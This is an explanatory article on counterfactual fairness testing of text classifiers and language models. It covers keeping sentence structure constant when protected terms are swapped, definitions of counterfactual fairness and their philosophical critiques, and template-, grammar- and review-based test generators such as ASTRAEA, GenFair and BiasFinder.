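# Counterfactual fairness tests on text: keeping sentence structure constant when protected attributes are swapped

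## What a counterfactual test on text is, and why only one thing may change

A counterfactual fairness test on text checks whether a language model's answer depends on a characteristic such as gender, race or religion when it shouldn't. The tester takes a text that mentions the characteristic, writes a second version that changes it, gives both to the model and compares the answers. If the answers differ, the model may be biased. The tester doesn't need access to the model's internals or a list of correct answers. But the two texts must match in every other respect that matters, which is often hard to achieve because replacing a word can also change the grammar or meaning of the sentence around it.

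An early example comes from toxicity classifiers, programs that estimate how likely an online comment is to be rude enough to drive people out of a discussion. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, trained one on Wikipedia comments that human raters had labelled toxic or non-toxic. The classifier gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98, meaning almost certainly toxic, and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.02, though neither sentence insults anyone. The training data probably caused the difference. Earlier work had found that words like "gay" appeared relatively often in comments labelled toxic, so a classifier could learn to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity. The model was a convolutional network, much simpler than today's chat models, and its scores are dated, but the pair of sentences is still one of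 the clearest illustrations of the method.

Sexual orientation is the protected attribute in this example. A protected attribute is a characteristic that should not affect a model's answer without good reason. *Fairness Testing*, a survey by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), gives sex, race, age and physical ability as examples. The word "gay" is the protected term, the word or phrase that states or signals the attribute. The two sentences form a counterfactual pair. Testers usually want thousands of pairs, so they use a program to look up protected terms in a word list and substitute others. The changed text is called a mutant.

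Ordinary software tests compare an output with the correct output, so somebody has to supply the correct output for every input, which takes a lot of work for free text. A metamorphic test avoids this by checking only whether the outputs for two related inputs are related as expected. Under the definition in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), the test reports a fault when the inputs are related as required but the outputs are not. The expected relation need not be equality. For example, *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* (2026) includes a test in which a patient becomes ten years older and the predicted risk of dying in hospital should rise. The same paper treats fairness testing as the special case where only protected attributes change in the input and the output should stay the same.

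A flip is a change in the model's answer between the two texts of a pair. Garg and colleagues set the cutoff for a toxic label at 0.5 when they measured accuracy, and at that cutoff the gay/straight pair flips from toxic to non-toxic. Counting flips misses score changes that don't cross the cutoff. The same classifier gave "Some people are Muslim" 0.46 and "Some people are Christian" 0.04. Both scores are below the cutoff, so this pair doesn't count as a flip despite a gap of 0.42. Testers who can see a model's scores therefore often report the average gap as well as the flip rate, the share of pairs that flip.

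Some flips are false alarms, which the tester counts as bias although the pair was invalid or the change had another cause. A metamorphic test may report a fault only if the relation between the *inputs* holds, and a program that swaps words from a list cannot check whether it does. Such false alarms also occur outside fairness testing. *Intergenerational Test Generation for Natural Language Processing Applications* (2023) studied automatically generated tests for three language tasks. Human judges reviewed the suspected bugs and found that grammatical or semantic errors in the generated texts caused some of the false alarms in all three tasks.

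### The one-change rule

The reason for insisting on a single change is simple arithmetic. For any counterfactual pair,

*observed difference = effect of the attribute + effect of everything else that changed*

The tester sees only the left-hand side, which is not enough to determine the two unknown effects. If the score rises by 0.3, the attribute may account for all of the rise or none of it, or it may have raised the score by 0.5 while some other change lowered it by 0.2. A difference of zero is no more informative, since opposite effects can cancel and hide a real bias. Treating the effects as a sum is also a simplification, because the other changes may alter how strongly the attribute matters, which makes its effect even harder to isolate. The tester can read the attribute's effect directly from a single pair only if the last term is zero or close to it.

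A second pair, invented for illustration, starts with the sentence "Her friends are kind." A program swaps words using a list that maps "her" to "him", which is right for "I saw her" but wrong here, so the mutant reads "Him friends are kind." If the toxicity score goes up, the cause may be the change in gender or the broken grammar. If ungrammatical sentences were more common among the toxic comments in the training data, the classifier might score the mutant higher regardless of gender. We can't tell from the two scores alone which explanation is correct.

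A third sentence, "His friends are kind", differs from the original only in gender, so comparing those two gives the effect of gender. Comparing "His friends are kind" with "Him friends are kind" gives the effect of the grammatical error. Replacing "His" with "Him" is an example of a control edit, a rewording that keeps the protected attribute the same and shows how much the answer still changes.

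Using a large number of pairs solves only part of the problem. If the other changes push the answer up in some pairs and down in others, they tend to cancel in an average that keeps track of direction. They don't cancel when the error is systematic, as with a bad entry in a word list, which breaks every sentence of the same form in the same way. They also don't cancel in a flip rate, which counts flips in both directions.

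The flip rate can be much larger than the net gap. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave language models 24,024 pairs of job applicants who differed only in having a distinctively White or distinctively Black name, and asked whether to call each applicant back. GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, gave different answers in 1,396 pairs, a flip rate of 5.8%. It favoured the White name in 953 of those pairs and the Black name in 443, which leaves a net gap of 510 pairs, or 2.12 percentage points. The flip rate is therefore nearly three times the net gap. The 443 flips in favour of the Black name may not all be noise, since particular names or jobs may matter, but the flip rate alone would exaggerate how consistently the model favoured White names.

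The one-change rule can't be satisfied literally. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that every edit to a text is what causal inference researchers call a compound treatment, because changing an attribute requires changing words, which changes other properties too. Even in the gay/straight pair, "straight" is longer than "gay", usually appears near different words, and also means "not bent". These differences could easily explain a gap of 0.03 between two harmless sentences, but they don't plausibly explain a gap of 0.96.

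Wording can affect a model's output enough to change the verdict of a fairness test. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, tested one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on descriptions of Christian and Muslim men and women, and counted how often its output contained stereotyped keywords. The rate exceeded 5% for all four groups when the prompt asked for the continuation of a story, and stayed under 5% for all four when it asked for a human-resources memo. Changing the whole task is a much bigger edit than swapping a word, so this comparison doesn't measure the error in a carefully matched pair. But it shows why testers can't assume that the rest of the text has no effect.

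### Part-of-speech tags and dependency trees

To check automatically that a swap hasn't changed the grammar, a program needs descriptions of each sentence's grammar that it can compare. Two standard kinds of description are part-of-speech tags and dependency trees. A part-of-speech tag labels a word's grammatical class, such as JJ for an adjective or NNS for a plural noun. NYU's *Penn Part of Speech Tags* lists the tags used here, which come from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text annotated with its grammar.

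A dependency tree records how the words in a sentence are grammatically related. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Speech and Language Processing* that each link runs from a head, the organising word, to a dependent, which modifies or completes it, and has a label naming their grammatical relation. The links form a tree if one word, the root, has no head, every other word has exactly one head, and exactly one path leads from the root to each word. A program called a parser produces the tree.

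Here is the full analysis of "Some people are gay."

| Word | Tag | Meaning of the tag | Head | Label of the link |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Some | DT | determiner | people | det (determiner) |
| people | NNS | plural noun | gay | nsubj (subject) |
| are | VBP | present-tense verb, not third person singular | gay | cop (copula, a linking verb) |
| gay | JJ | adjective | none | root |
| . | . | end of sentence | gay | punct (punctuation) |

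The labels follow Universal Dependencies, a shared annotation scheme for more than 100 languages. In the guideline page Universal Dependencies' *cop*, the root of "Bill is honest" is "honest", not the verb, as readers who learned grammar at school may expect. "Bill" is the subject of "honest", and "is" is attached to it as the copula. "Some people are gay" has the same structure, with one extra link from "people" to "Some".

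Replacing "gay" with "straight" changes only that word in the table. The new word is also an adjective and the root, and the other words attach to it by the same links with the same labels. By this measure, the pair differs only in the protected term.

The tags of the broken pair don't match. For "Her friends are kind." they are PRP$ (possessive pronoun), NNS, VBP, JJ and the full stop. "Kind" is the root, with "friends" as its subject, "are" as its copula and the full stop as its punctuation. "Her" attaches to "friends" with the label nmod:poss, for a possessor. In "Him friends are kind." the first word is tagged PRP (personal pronoun), and a pronoun of that class can't be a possessor. *HInter* (Souani, Soremekun and colleagues, 2025), which presents a bias-testing tool for language models, gives this mismatch between "his" and "him" as its example of a mutant to discard. The automatic comparison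 that rejects it is a structure check.

Comparing parses checks only grammar, so it cannot detect pairs of texts that should get different answers from a model. For example, "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" have the same tags and the same tree, but people use only the first as an insult. Garg and colleagues call such a pair an asymmetric counterfactual.

### Uses in 2026

Researchers first ran these tests on classifiers, which remain the easy case because they return a label or a score. Chat models return prose, so the tester has to decide which feature of the answer should stay equal. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) put one of eight identity statements in front of 30 requests for career advice. Neither GPT-4 nor a Llama model refused anybody, but GPT-4 used more hedging words, such as "might" and "perhaps", with younger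 men than with older US-born women. The evidence is thin because the study compared 28 pairs of identities on each measure without correcting for multiple comparisons, and chance alone would make one or two of the 28 differences look significant at the usual threshold. Developers also use counterfactual pairs in training. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes a reward computed on matched prompts that reduces differences between groups, while the model still adapts its answers where the demographic information is relevant.

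The stakes are highest for decision aids, where the model's answer may affect who gets a job or a treatment. Some audits of these aids add a phrase instead of swapping one. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) compares the model's answers to a case description with and without a block of patient context that holds a single new phrase. Under the one-change rule, a difference between these answers calls for some caution, because it combines the effect of the phrase with the effect of adding a block. Comparing two phrases inside the same block avoids this problem.

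In November 2026, Young and Matthews used the stricter design in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* They presented cases of patients in pain under eight identities, four races by two sexes, and kept every other token (a word or piece of a word that a model reads as a unit) fixed. In one condition, the prompt stated race and sex. In another, only the patient's name signalled them. For the cases the researchers wrote themselves, they used two names per group so that the effect of a particular name would not be mistaken for an effect of race. The models rated the pain and decided on opioids, and the researchers compared each patient with a White man who had the same case and the same random seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices as it generates text. They also reran identical prompts to measure how often a model changed its answer anyway. A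 flip rate below this noise floor is not evidence of bias.

None of the 1,386 comparisons across 24 configurations of 17 models remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Differences in rated pain were equivalent to zero within a margin of one point on a ten-point scale. The result for opioids is weaker because the smaller of the audit's two studies could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model affected responses far more than the patient's identity did. The White male reference patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings.

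## Theory: what should stay fixed when the attribute changes

The one-change rule doesn't specify what counts as a second change. Suppose a job application comes from a woman called Emily who plays netball. If she were a man, her parents would have chosen another name, and she probably wouldn't play netball, because few men do. A tester checking how a model would treat her as a man has to decide whether to change the name and the hobby along with the pronoun. The right choice depends on which of two definitions of fairness the tester uses.

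### Counterfactual fairness

The older definition comes from causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies what would happen if something were different. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group.

To make this precise they use a causal model, which is a set of variables with an equation for each that computes its value from its causes. Let A be the protected attribute, X the person's other recorded features and Ŷ the prediction. U stands for the background variables, causes such as talent or upbringing that nobody has recorded and that nothing else in the model influences. The prediction is counterfactually fair if, for any person with features x and attribute a,

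P(Ŷ(A←a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every other value a′ of the attribute. The left side is the probability of prediction y when the attribute keeps its actual value. The right side is the same probability after we set the attribute to a′. The part after the bar is identical on both sides because both describe the same person.

Computing the right side takes three steps. First, abduction estimates the person's background variables from the record. Next, action sets A to a′. Finally, prediction recomputes everything A influences, with the background variables unchanged. So whatever the attribute causes, directly or through other features, changes with it, and only features that don't depend on the attribute stay fixed. Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor using only such features is always counterfactually fair.

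Their example of a car insurer shows how much this differs from ignoring the attribute. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. People of a certain race also tend to prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive or accident-prone than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by colour alone will overcharge people of that race, even though it never uses race. In a linear model, an insurer that uses both colour and race can subtract the part of the preference that comes from race, which leaves a measure of aggressiveness and makes the prices fair.

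The definition requires a lot of causal knowledge. Kusner and colleagues also predicted first-year grades from a survey of 21,790 law students. They believed that race and sex influenced every recorded grade and test score, so none of these was safe to use directly. Instead they assumed an unrecorded variable, "knowledge", and estimated it from the scores. Predicting from this estimate raised the root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical size of a mistake, to 0.929, from 0.873 for a model using all features. The new predictions are fair only if the assumed causal model is right, and Kusner and colleagues concede that data can't establish this. Infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations, and even experiments on every variable wouldn't single one out.

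### A counterfactual text, worked out

This example applies the three steps to an invented text: "Emily is a qualified accountant. She plays netball." The protected attribute is gender, and the causal model has three equations.

- **First name:** the parents had one name ready for a girl and another for a boy, and used the one that applied.
- **Hobby:** a woman who likes team sports plays netball, a man who likes them plays rugby, and anyone who doesn't like them plays chess.
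- **Qualification:** it depends on exam results, which gender doesn't influence.

The background variables are the two names, the liking for team sports and the exam results. In the abduction step, we infer from the text that the girl's name was Emily, that she likes team sports and that she passed her exams. The text doesn't include the boy's name, so the model can supply only probabilities, say 60% for James and 40% for Jack. In the action step, we set the gender to male. The more likely result of the prediction step is then "James is a qualified accountant. He plays rugby."

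The name, pronoun and hobby have changed, but the qualification has not. The definition compares probabilities because the boy's name is uncertain, which makes two counterfactual texts possible.

Every equation here is open to dispute. Many women play rugby, for example. If gender affects who gets encouraged to study accounting, the qualification also depends on gender, so the counterfactual James might be an engineer. The test would then compare an accountant with an engineer, but testers of hiring tools usually want to compare equally qualified people.

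### Counterfactual token fairness

Garg and colleagues built on this work but chose a narrower definition that doesn't require anyone to write down a causal model. Let f(x) be the classifier's score for a text x. The tester draws up a list of identity terms. If one of them occurs in x, a program replaces it throughout with another term from the list, which gives a mutant x′. The classifier satisfies counterfactual token fairness if

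|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

for every text and every substitution from the list. The number ε is the largest difference the tester is willing to tolerate.

The counterfactual token fairness gap is the average absolute difference, |f(x) − f(x′)|, between a classifier's score for a text x and its score for each mutant x′, averaged again over all texts that have mutants. Because the differences are absolute, opposite biases don't cancel. Garg and colleagues measured a gap of 0.140 for their original classifier on non-toxic forum comments. They used only comments of at most ten tokens, because swaps are more likely to make sense in short texts.

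A small average can hide a serious violation. With a list of 50 terms, a comment that contains one of them has 49 mutants. If 48 of these get the same score as the original and one differs by 0.98, the gap for that comment is 0.98/49 = 0.02, but the classifier still violates the definition for any ε below 0.98.

A classifier can have a gap of zero and still give wrong scores. Blindness, one of the remedies Garg and colleagues tried, replaces every listed term with the same placeholder, so the gap for those terms has to be zero. It lowered the score for "Some people are gay" from 0.98 to 0.61, but it also gave "Some people are straight" 0.61, so both harmless sentences now counted as toxic. Blindness also did nothing for terms missing from the list, such as "Christian". "Some people are Christian" scored 0.16, while the sentence about Muslims scored 0.61. That difference of 0.45 is slightly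 larger than the original classifier's 0.42.

### How the two definitions disagree

A token swap changes only the listed words. If the list contains pronouns and first names, Emily's application becomes "James is a qualified accountant. He plays netball." The swap leaves netball in place, even though in the causal model the application mentions it because Emily is a woman.

Suppose two simple screening programs each give every qualified accountant 50 points. One adds 10 points if the application mentions rugby. The other adds 10 points for liking team sports, which it detects from a mention of netball in a woman's application or rugby in a man's.

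| Text | Program with a rugby bonus | Program with a team-sport bonus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original: Emily, netball | 50 | 60 |
| Token swap: James, netball | 50 | 50 |
| Causal counterfactual: James, rugby | 60 | 60 |

The program with the rugby bonus passes the token test but fails the test of Kusner and colleagues, because Emily would have scored higher as a man. The program with the team-sport bonus fails the token test but passes theirs, because her liking for team sports would earn her the bonus as a man too. A structure check doesn't help choose between the tests, because "She plays netball", "He plays netball" and "He plays rugby" all have the same part-of-speech tags and dependency tree.

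The choice depends on which influences of gender the tester considers unfair. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) discusses at length a standard example, graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap vanished within departments, because women applied more often to the competitive ones. Researchers can calculate a "controlled direct effect" by holding the department fixed and changing only the applicant's sex. A token swap holds Emily's hobby fixed in the same way. Kusner and colleagues' definition also counts gender's influence through the hobby, although they mention variants that exempt some causal routes. An employer who doesn't need rugby players has no reason to exempt the route through the hobby, so the token definition would miss a real unfairness in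 a hiring test.

Token swaps can also produce texts that hardly anyone would write. Garg and colleagues point out that the natural counterpart of "Christians go to church" is "Jews go to temple", which requires changing two words. Lohia (2022), in *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification*, gives the example "The statue of Christ is magnificent in the church." Swapping only one word puts Vishnu in a church or Christ in a temple, so Lohia's program swaps several listed words, both separately and together.

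This is a step towards a causal counterfactual, but the program takes the connections from word lists, so it would still leave Emily's netball unchanged. It also makes flips harder to interpret. When "white man" becomes "black woman", the tester can't tell whether race or gender caused a flip. One extension also replaces words that strongly influence the classifier with their opposites, so "a polite white man" can become "a rude black woman", and a flip may then have nothing to do with race or gender.

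### Flipping one field or letting the change spread

Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, compared the two approaches on real tabular records with fixed fields, not texts. One dataset describes children who may have a urinary tract infection. The other describes criminal defendants, and the task is to predict whether they will reoffend within two years. The protected attribute is race, recorded as one of two values.

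Anderson and colleagues made one group of counterfactuals by flipping only the race field. For the other, they gave each record to Llama 3 8B, a small language model, and told it to change whatever else race plausibly influences while avoiding stereotypes. They then discarded 127 of 398 records for the children and 843 of 3,696 for the defendants because those records violated causal links estimated from the data.

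They used both groups to reduce the influence of race on a prediction model. Their method, activation steering, compares the model's internal activity on an original record and its counterfactual, then shifts that activity along the difference. They learned each correction from one data set and tested it on both, for a total of four trials for each kind of counterfactual. They measured the average change in predicted probability between a record and its counterfactual.

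Corrections learned from flipped records reduced this effect by 0.089 to 0.154 in three of the four trials, and accuracy fell by 1 to 5.5 percentage points. In the fourth, where the correction was learned from the defendants' records and tested on the same data, the effect rose by 0.165. Corrections learned from the language model's counterfactuals reduced the effect in all four trials, but only by 0.018 to 0.088, and accuracy never fell by more than 2 points.

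Anderson and colleagues suspect that flipping one field can produce unrealistic records, so that the correction partly removes the model's reaction to the unrealism. This seems plausible for the defendants, whose records include the number of earlier offences. That number may depend on race if police watch some neighbourhoods more closely. But as Anderson and colleagues acknowledge, the two groups of counterfactuals also differed in size and filtering. The language model also received no causal rules, so how it changed the other fields reflects whatever a small model from 2024 had learned about race. The experiment is decent evidence that the choice of counterfactual matters, but weak evidence about which choice is better. Its figures don't apply to text, where a change can also break the grammar.

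### The objection that race and sex can't change alone

Both definitions change an attribute and keep something else the same. Several critics think this makes no sense for race or sex. The familiar, practical version of the objection is that nobody can change a person's race for an experiment. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, considers this a minor problem. Audit studies already get around it by sending employers matched applications with different signals of race.

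Kohler-Hausmann herself objects that race is not a separable trait. On the constructivist view of race, social practices such as slavery, segregation and immigration law created the racial categories and gave them their meaning, so a signal of race changes how people read everything else about a person. If a city has long neglected its Black schools, an employer may value the same high-school diploma differently depending on the applicant's race. Similarly, a man and a woman who apply for a job with identical résumés and wear identical skirts differ in more than sex, because a skirt means something different on a man.

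Hu and Kohler-Hausmann raise the same objection to causal models. These models assume modularity, meaning that we can alter one causal link without changing the other links or the meaning of the variables. In their first example, believing in the resurrection and going to Mass on Sunday are part of what Catholicism is, not *effects* of being Catholic, and if all Catholics gave them up, the word "Catholic" would refer to something else. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that sex as a social status works the same way, and that the association of mathematics with men is part of it. If they are right, the equation that makes Emily's hobby an effect of her gender is already a mistake.

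The definition of Kusner and colleagues keeps fixed whatever doesn't depend on race. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask how a modeller can know what that is. The answer depends on what the modeller takes race to be, and people disagree about that. Kusner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They treat "changing race" as shorthand for many specific changes, and they describe experiments with names on job applications as changing one aspect of race, its perception. Kasirzadeh and Smart object that there is no agreed account of the perception of race either. They don't reject every use of counterfactuals, but they want modellers to state and defend these choices openly.

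Garg and colleagues reply more simply that they change words in a text, not the identities of people. This answers the charge that the change is undefined, because anyone can replace "gay" with "straight" and get the same two scores.

However, the reply limits the conclusion to the effect of a word. The skirt example also applies to text. "She wore a skirt to the interview" and "He wore a skirt to the interview" differ by one pronoun and have the same parse, but the second describes something much more unusual. Whether a hiring model should rate the two applicants equally depends on what we think about dress codes at work. The choice of which words to swap also needs a justification from outside the test. Swapping "freckled" for "unfreckled" might produce a gap too, but Kohler-Hausmann argues that disliking freckles is merely a personal taste, because freckles have no history of disadvantage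 attached to them. In social science, according to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), the predominant view in causal inference similarly defines the effect of race as the effect of *perceived* race and commonly equates this with discrimination. Testers of language models make the same inference when they go straight from a word effect to a claim of racial bias.

Kohler-Hausmann still accepts that audits can provide evidence of discrimination, and argues that they are persuasive because most people share the moral judgement that the applicants in them deserve equal treatment. I think the gay/straight pair is convincing for the same reason, since almost everyone agrees that neither sentence is toxic. Matching the words more carefully won't create that agreement where people don't already have it.

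### What a reader infers from the changed word

Even if every other word stays the same, a reader may draw new conclusions from the word that changed. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, studied this problem in surveys that describe a made-up situation and vary one detail. They call two versions information equivalent if both leave readers with the same beliefs about the background of the situation. In symbols,

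B(Z = 1) = B(Z = 0)

for every reader, where Z is the version and B stands for the reader's beliefs about the background. The background consists of features that the varied detail doesn't affect in the real world. Kusner and colleagues hold the same kind of features fixed in their causal model. A token swap holds only the words fixed, and readers also form beliefs about things the words don't mention.

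Dafoe and colleagues described a country developing nuclear weapons to 3,080 Americans, telling some that it was a democracy and others that it was not. They then asked what ten background features, such as the country's region and wealth, had been like ten years earlier, so that readers wouldn't treat them as results of democracy. In the basic version, the two groups gave significantly different answers about all ten. For example, readers thought the democracy was richer and more likely to be mostly white and Christian. These inferences are sensible, since democracy is correlated with these features in the real world.

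Asking readers to treat the situation as abstract had no effect. Stating the country's alliances and trade reduced the differences on those points and closely related ones, but not on region, wealth, religion, race or oil. The most effective version made the type of government depend on chance. A gunman shot the president of a fragile democracy, and the president either survived or died, with the death leading to a military coup.

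It is hard to imagine a similar story that assigns race by luck. Dafoe and colleagues also repeated an experiment about welfare applicants with names like Emily or Latoya, which signal more than race. Adding an assessment of the applicant's work made readers' assumptions about the two applicants more similar on most points, but they still differed on childhood poverty and the chance of having another child.

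An example with invented numbers shows how such inferences affect a fairness test. Suppose a hiring model scores "a Muslim accountant" and "a Christian accountant", and deducts 10 points multiplied by the probability that the applicant's degree is foreign. If it estimates that probability at 40% for the Muslim and 10% for the Christian, it deducts 4 points from the Muslim's score and 1 from the Christian's. This creates a 3-point gap, although religion itself has no weight in the score. If both texts mention a degree from Ohio State University, both deductions fall to zero and the gap disappears.

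Whether those 3 points are a false alarm depends on what the tester claims. The Muslim applicant loses them whatever the reason, so the tester can truthfully report that the model treats the two texts differently. Claiming that the model penalises religion itself requires information equivalence. Adding details to both texts helps, but Dafoe and colleagues warn that fixing too many makes a scenario implausible, like a Western European democracy under Sharia law.

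The readers in these experiments were people. Language models learn from human writing, so they probably make many of the same inferences, but a tester can check this. Dafoe and colleagues recommend placebo tests, in which the tester asks about background features that should be the same in both versions. For the two accountants, the tester could ask the model where each one probably studied. Different answers would mean the pair is not information equivalent, even if the two parses match.

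## Tests built from templates and grammars

The easiest way to get two texts with the same structure is to write one sentence with a gap in it and fill the gap twice. Testers call the sentence a template and the gap a slot. In 2018, Kiritchenko and Mohammad built the Equity Evaluation Corpus, a set of test sentences, from eleven templates. *BiasFinder* (Asyrofi, Yang and colleagues, 2021) lists all eleven. One is "The situation makes [person] feel [emotion]." The first slot takes 60 names and phrases, such as "my son" and "my daughter", and the second takes 20 emotion words, so this template yields 1,200 sentences.

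Testers can compare the structures of sentences from the same template without parsing them. Everything outside the slot is identical, so the structures match as long as the two fillers have the same structure. Swapping "my son" for "my daughter" preserves the structure, but swapping a bare name for "my daughter" doesn't, because "my" adds a word and a link to the parse tree. Some slots also depend on each other. In the template "[person] found himself/herself in a/an [emotion] situation", the pronoun has to agree with the person and the article with the emotion word.

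### Generating pairs from a grammar

A grammar produces many sentence patterns instead of one. It consists of production rules, each of which lists what may replace a symbol. Soremekun, Udeshi and Chattopadhyay, in *ASTRAEA*, used such grammars to test 18 language-processing systems. The following miniature is invented for illustration, with a vertical bar between alternatives:

- SENTENCE → The PERSON VERB EMOTION.
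- PERSON → OCCUPATION | RELIGION person
- OCCUPATION → CEO | cleaner
- RELIGION → Christian | Hindu
- VERB → feels | seems
- EMOTION → enraged | content

To generate a pair, we start from SENTENCE and replace symbols until only the protected term remains to be chosen. Choosing OCCUPATION, "feels" and "enraged" gives "The OCCUPATION feels enraged." We then replace OCCUPATION with two different terms to get "The CEO feels enraged." and "The cleaner feels enraged." The other rule for PERSON can give "The Christian person seems content." and "The Hindu person seems content."

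The same grammar also generates "The CEO feels enraged." and "The Hindu person feels enraged." These aren't a valid pair, because the second has an adjective that the first lacks, and one names an occupation while the other names a religion. The sentences in a valid pair must use the same grammar rules in the same places until the step that picks the protected term.

The CEO and cleaner pair comes from Soremekun and colleagues, who test occupation as one of the attributes. Google's sentiment service, which rates how positive or negative a text is, scored the CEO sentence at −0.7 and the cleaner sentence at 0.6, although both people are angry. Their tool first generates sentences at random from the grammar. In a second phase, it favors the words that appeared most often in failures, which raised the failure rate by a factor of 1.6. Across both phases, the tool generated about 573,000 tests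 and found about 102,000 violations, or 18%. That figure doesn't estimate how often the systems are biased on ordinary text, because the tool searches for failures.

The grammar checker Grammarly accepted 97.4% of the generated sentences, but in a study with 205 participants, the sentences were 81% as meaningful as those written by people.

Soremekun and colleagues also retrained models on the generated sentences, which improved fairness by 76% on average. On Winogender, a separate dataset whose sentences don't follow the researchers' grammars, the improvement was 45%. The difference is weak evidence that some of what the models learned was specific to the grammars' patterns, because the two test sets differ in more than sentence structure.

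### GenFair: more faults, but from looser pairs

Srinivasan and Abdel (2025) argue in *GenFair* that templates and grammars produce too little variety. Their program started from 15 templates and varied the people in them by substituting other groups, intensifying or negating attributes, and pushing values to extremes, for example from young to old. It produced 37,000 starting texts, of which they used the first 7,000. A second program turned each starting text into a partner text by one of eight rules. GPT-4 and a Llama 3 model answered both texts, and a classifier labelled the emotional tone of each answer, such as happy, sad or angry. A pair counted as a fault if the tones broke the rule, which normally meant they differed.

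They compared this with two baselines of 7,000 starting texts each. The last column gives perplexity, which measures how poorly a small language model predicts the texts. Lower values mean more fluent English.

| Source of the starting texts | Fault rate, GPT-4 | Fault rate, Llama 3 | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GenFair | 0.73 | 0.69 | 291 |
| Templates | 0.54 | 0.51 | 116 |
| ASTRAEA-style grammar | 0.39 | 0.36 | 6,722 |

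A higher fault rate is better only if the faults are real, and several of the eight rules change more than the attribute. The clearest case is the "counterfactual" rule, whose example turns a young male nurse who is recognised for his patient care into a young female nurse who is *not* recognised for hers. A model that congratulates the first nurse and sympathises with the second has responded appropriately to both texts, but the test counts the difference as bias. Two other rules delete attributes, which also shortens the sentence. Another only reorders the attributes, turning "a talented, elderly Japanese chef" into "an elderly, Japanese, talented chef". Both texts describe the same person, so the chef's identity can't explain a difference in tone.

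Even the paper's worked example of a substitution changes more than gender. The first text describes a female *beginner* engineer in *severe* financial hardship, and the second describes a male *senior* engineer in financial hardship. Career advice for these two people should differ regardless of gender.

The two GenFair rules that exposed the most faults are each supposed to change a single attribute, so the negated counterfactual can't explain the whole rate. But each text received only one answer, and the paper gives the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, as 0.7 in one place and 0 in another. Without repeated answers to identical texts, nobody can tell how many of the tone differences are noise.

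The comparison also gives little evidence about grammars. The third row comes from a simplified version of ASTRAEA, not the original tool, with one main pattern, "The PERSON, who is an OCCUPATION from an ECONOMIC CONDITIONS, VERB OBJECT." Filling it literally with the listed values gives something like "The Islam Asian liberal, who is an lawyer from an low-income, feels happy." The perplexity of 6,722 suggests that many of the sentences were this bad. The two sentences in a pair may then share a structure that isn't grammatical English.

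*Efficient Fairness Testing in Large Language Models* (Giramata, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) ranks rules by how much the two texts in a pair differ, on the intuition that greater differences reveal more faults. This conflicts with the one-change rule. The paper's example pair, "The teacher explained the concept clearly." and "The engineer explained the idea effectively.", changes two other words as well as the occupation. This ranking found 22% more faults than a random order. Bias in the models could explain that result, but so could a tendency to answer different texts differently.

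### BiasFinder: templates made from real reviews

Handwritten templates are short and simple. Asyrofi and colleagues wanted longer and more natural texts, so their program, BiasFinder, turns existing film reviews and tweets into templates for testing sentiment classifiers.

The main difficulty is that a real text usually mentions a person several times. One review describes how Jake, "with all his knowledge of the great outdoors", walks into a dangerous mine. If a program changes only "Jake" to "Julia", the pronoun "his" no longer matches the name. BiasFinder avoids this mismatch in four steps.

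1. Coreference resolution, a technique that groups all expressions referring to the same thing, links "Jake", "his" and "He".
2. Named entity recognition, which finds names and sorts them into types, identifies "Jake" as a person.
3. The program replaces each mention with a slot that records its grammatical role. "He" becomes a slot for a subject pronoun and "his" a slot for a possessive.
4. It fills all the slots from one gender at a time, so "Julia" always comes with "her" and "She".

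Recording the grammatical role of each slot solves the problem with "her" from the first section, because the program can then choose correctly between "him" and "his". In phrases like "that guy from *Blade Runner*", the program uses a dependency parse to find the main noun, "guy", and turns it into a slot. A further version swaps occupations and links the article to the noun, so that "a teacher" becomes "an engineer".

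Coreference programs make mistakes, such as splitting one person into two. BiasFinder therefore keeps a text only if it finds exactly one group of expressions that refers to a person, and every expression in that group refers to a person. This makes the pairs more reliable but excludes many texts, such as reviews that discuss a couple, or a director and an actress. A dataset of 50,000 film reviews yielded 3,015 gender templates.

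BiasFinder found 42,349 gender violations in five classifiers trained on film reviews, compared with 22,942 for the Equity Evaluation Corpus. These totals exaggerate the number of separate problems. A template with 30 male and 30 female names produces 900 pairs, so if the classifier misjudges the version with one male name, it can produce 30 violations, one for each female name. The error may also have more to do with the name than with gender.

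Two native speakers rated samples of the mutants for fluency on a scale from 1 to 3. The gender mutants averaged 2.61, compared with 2.03 for MT-NLP, an earlier tool that alters existing sentences. The occupation mutants averaged 1.77. In one, the "driver of the tour car" became the "secretary of the tour car". A structure check would miss this error because both words are nouns.

### What happens when the template itself changes

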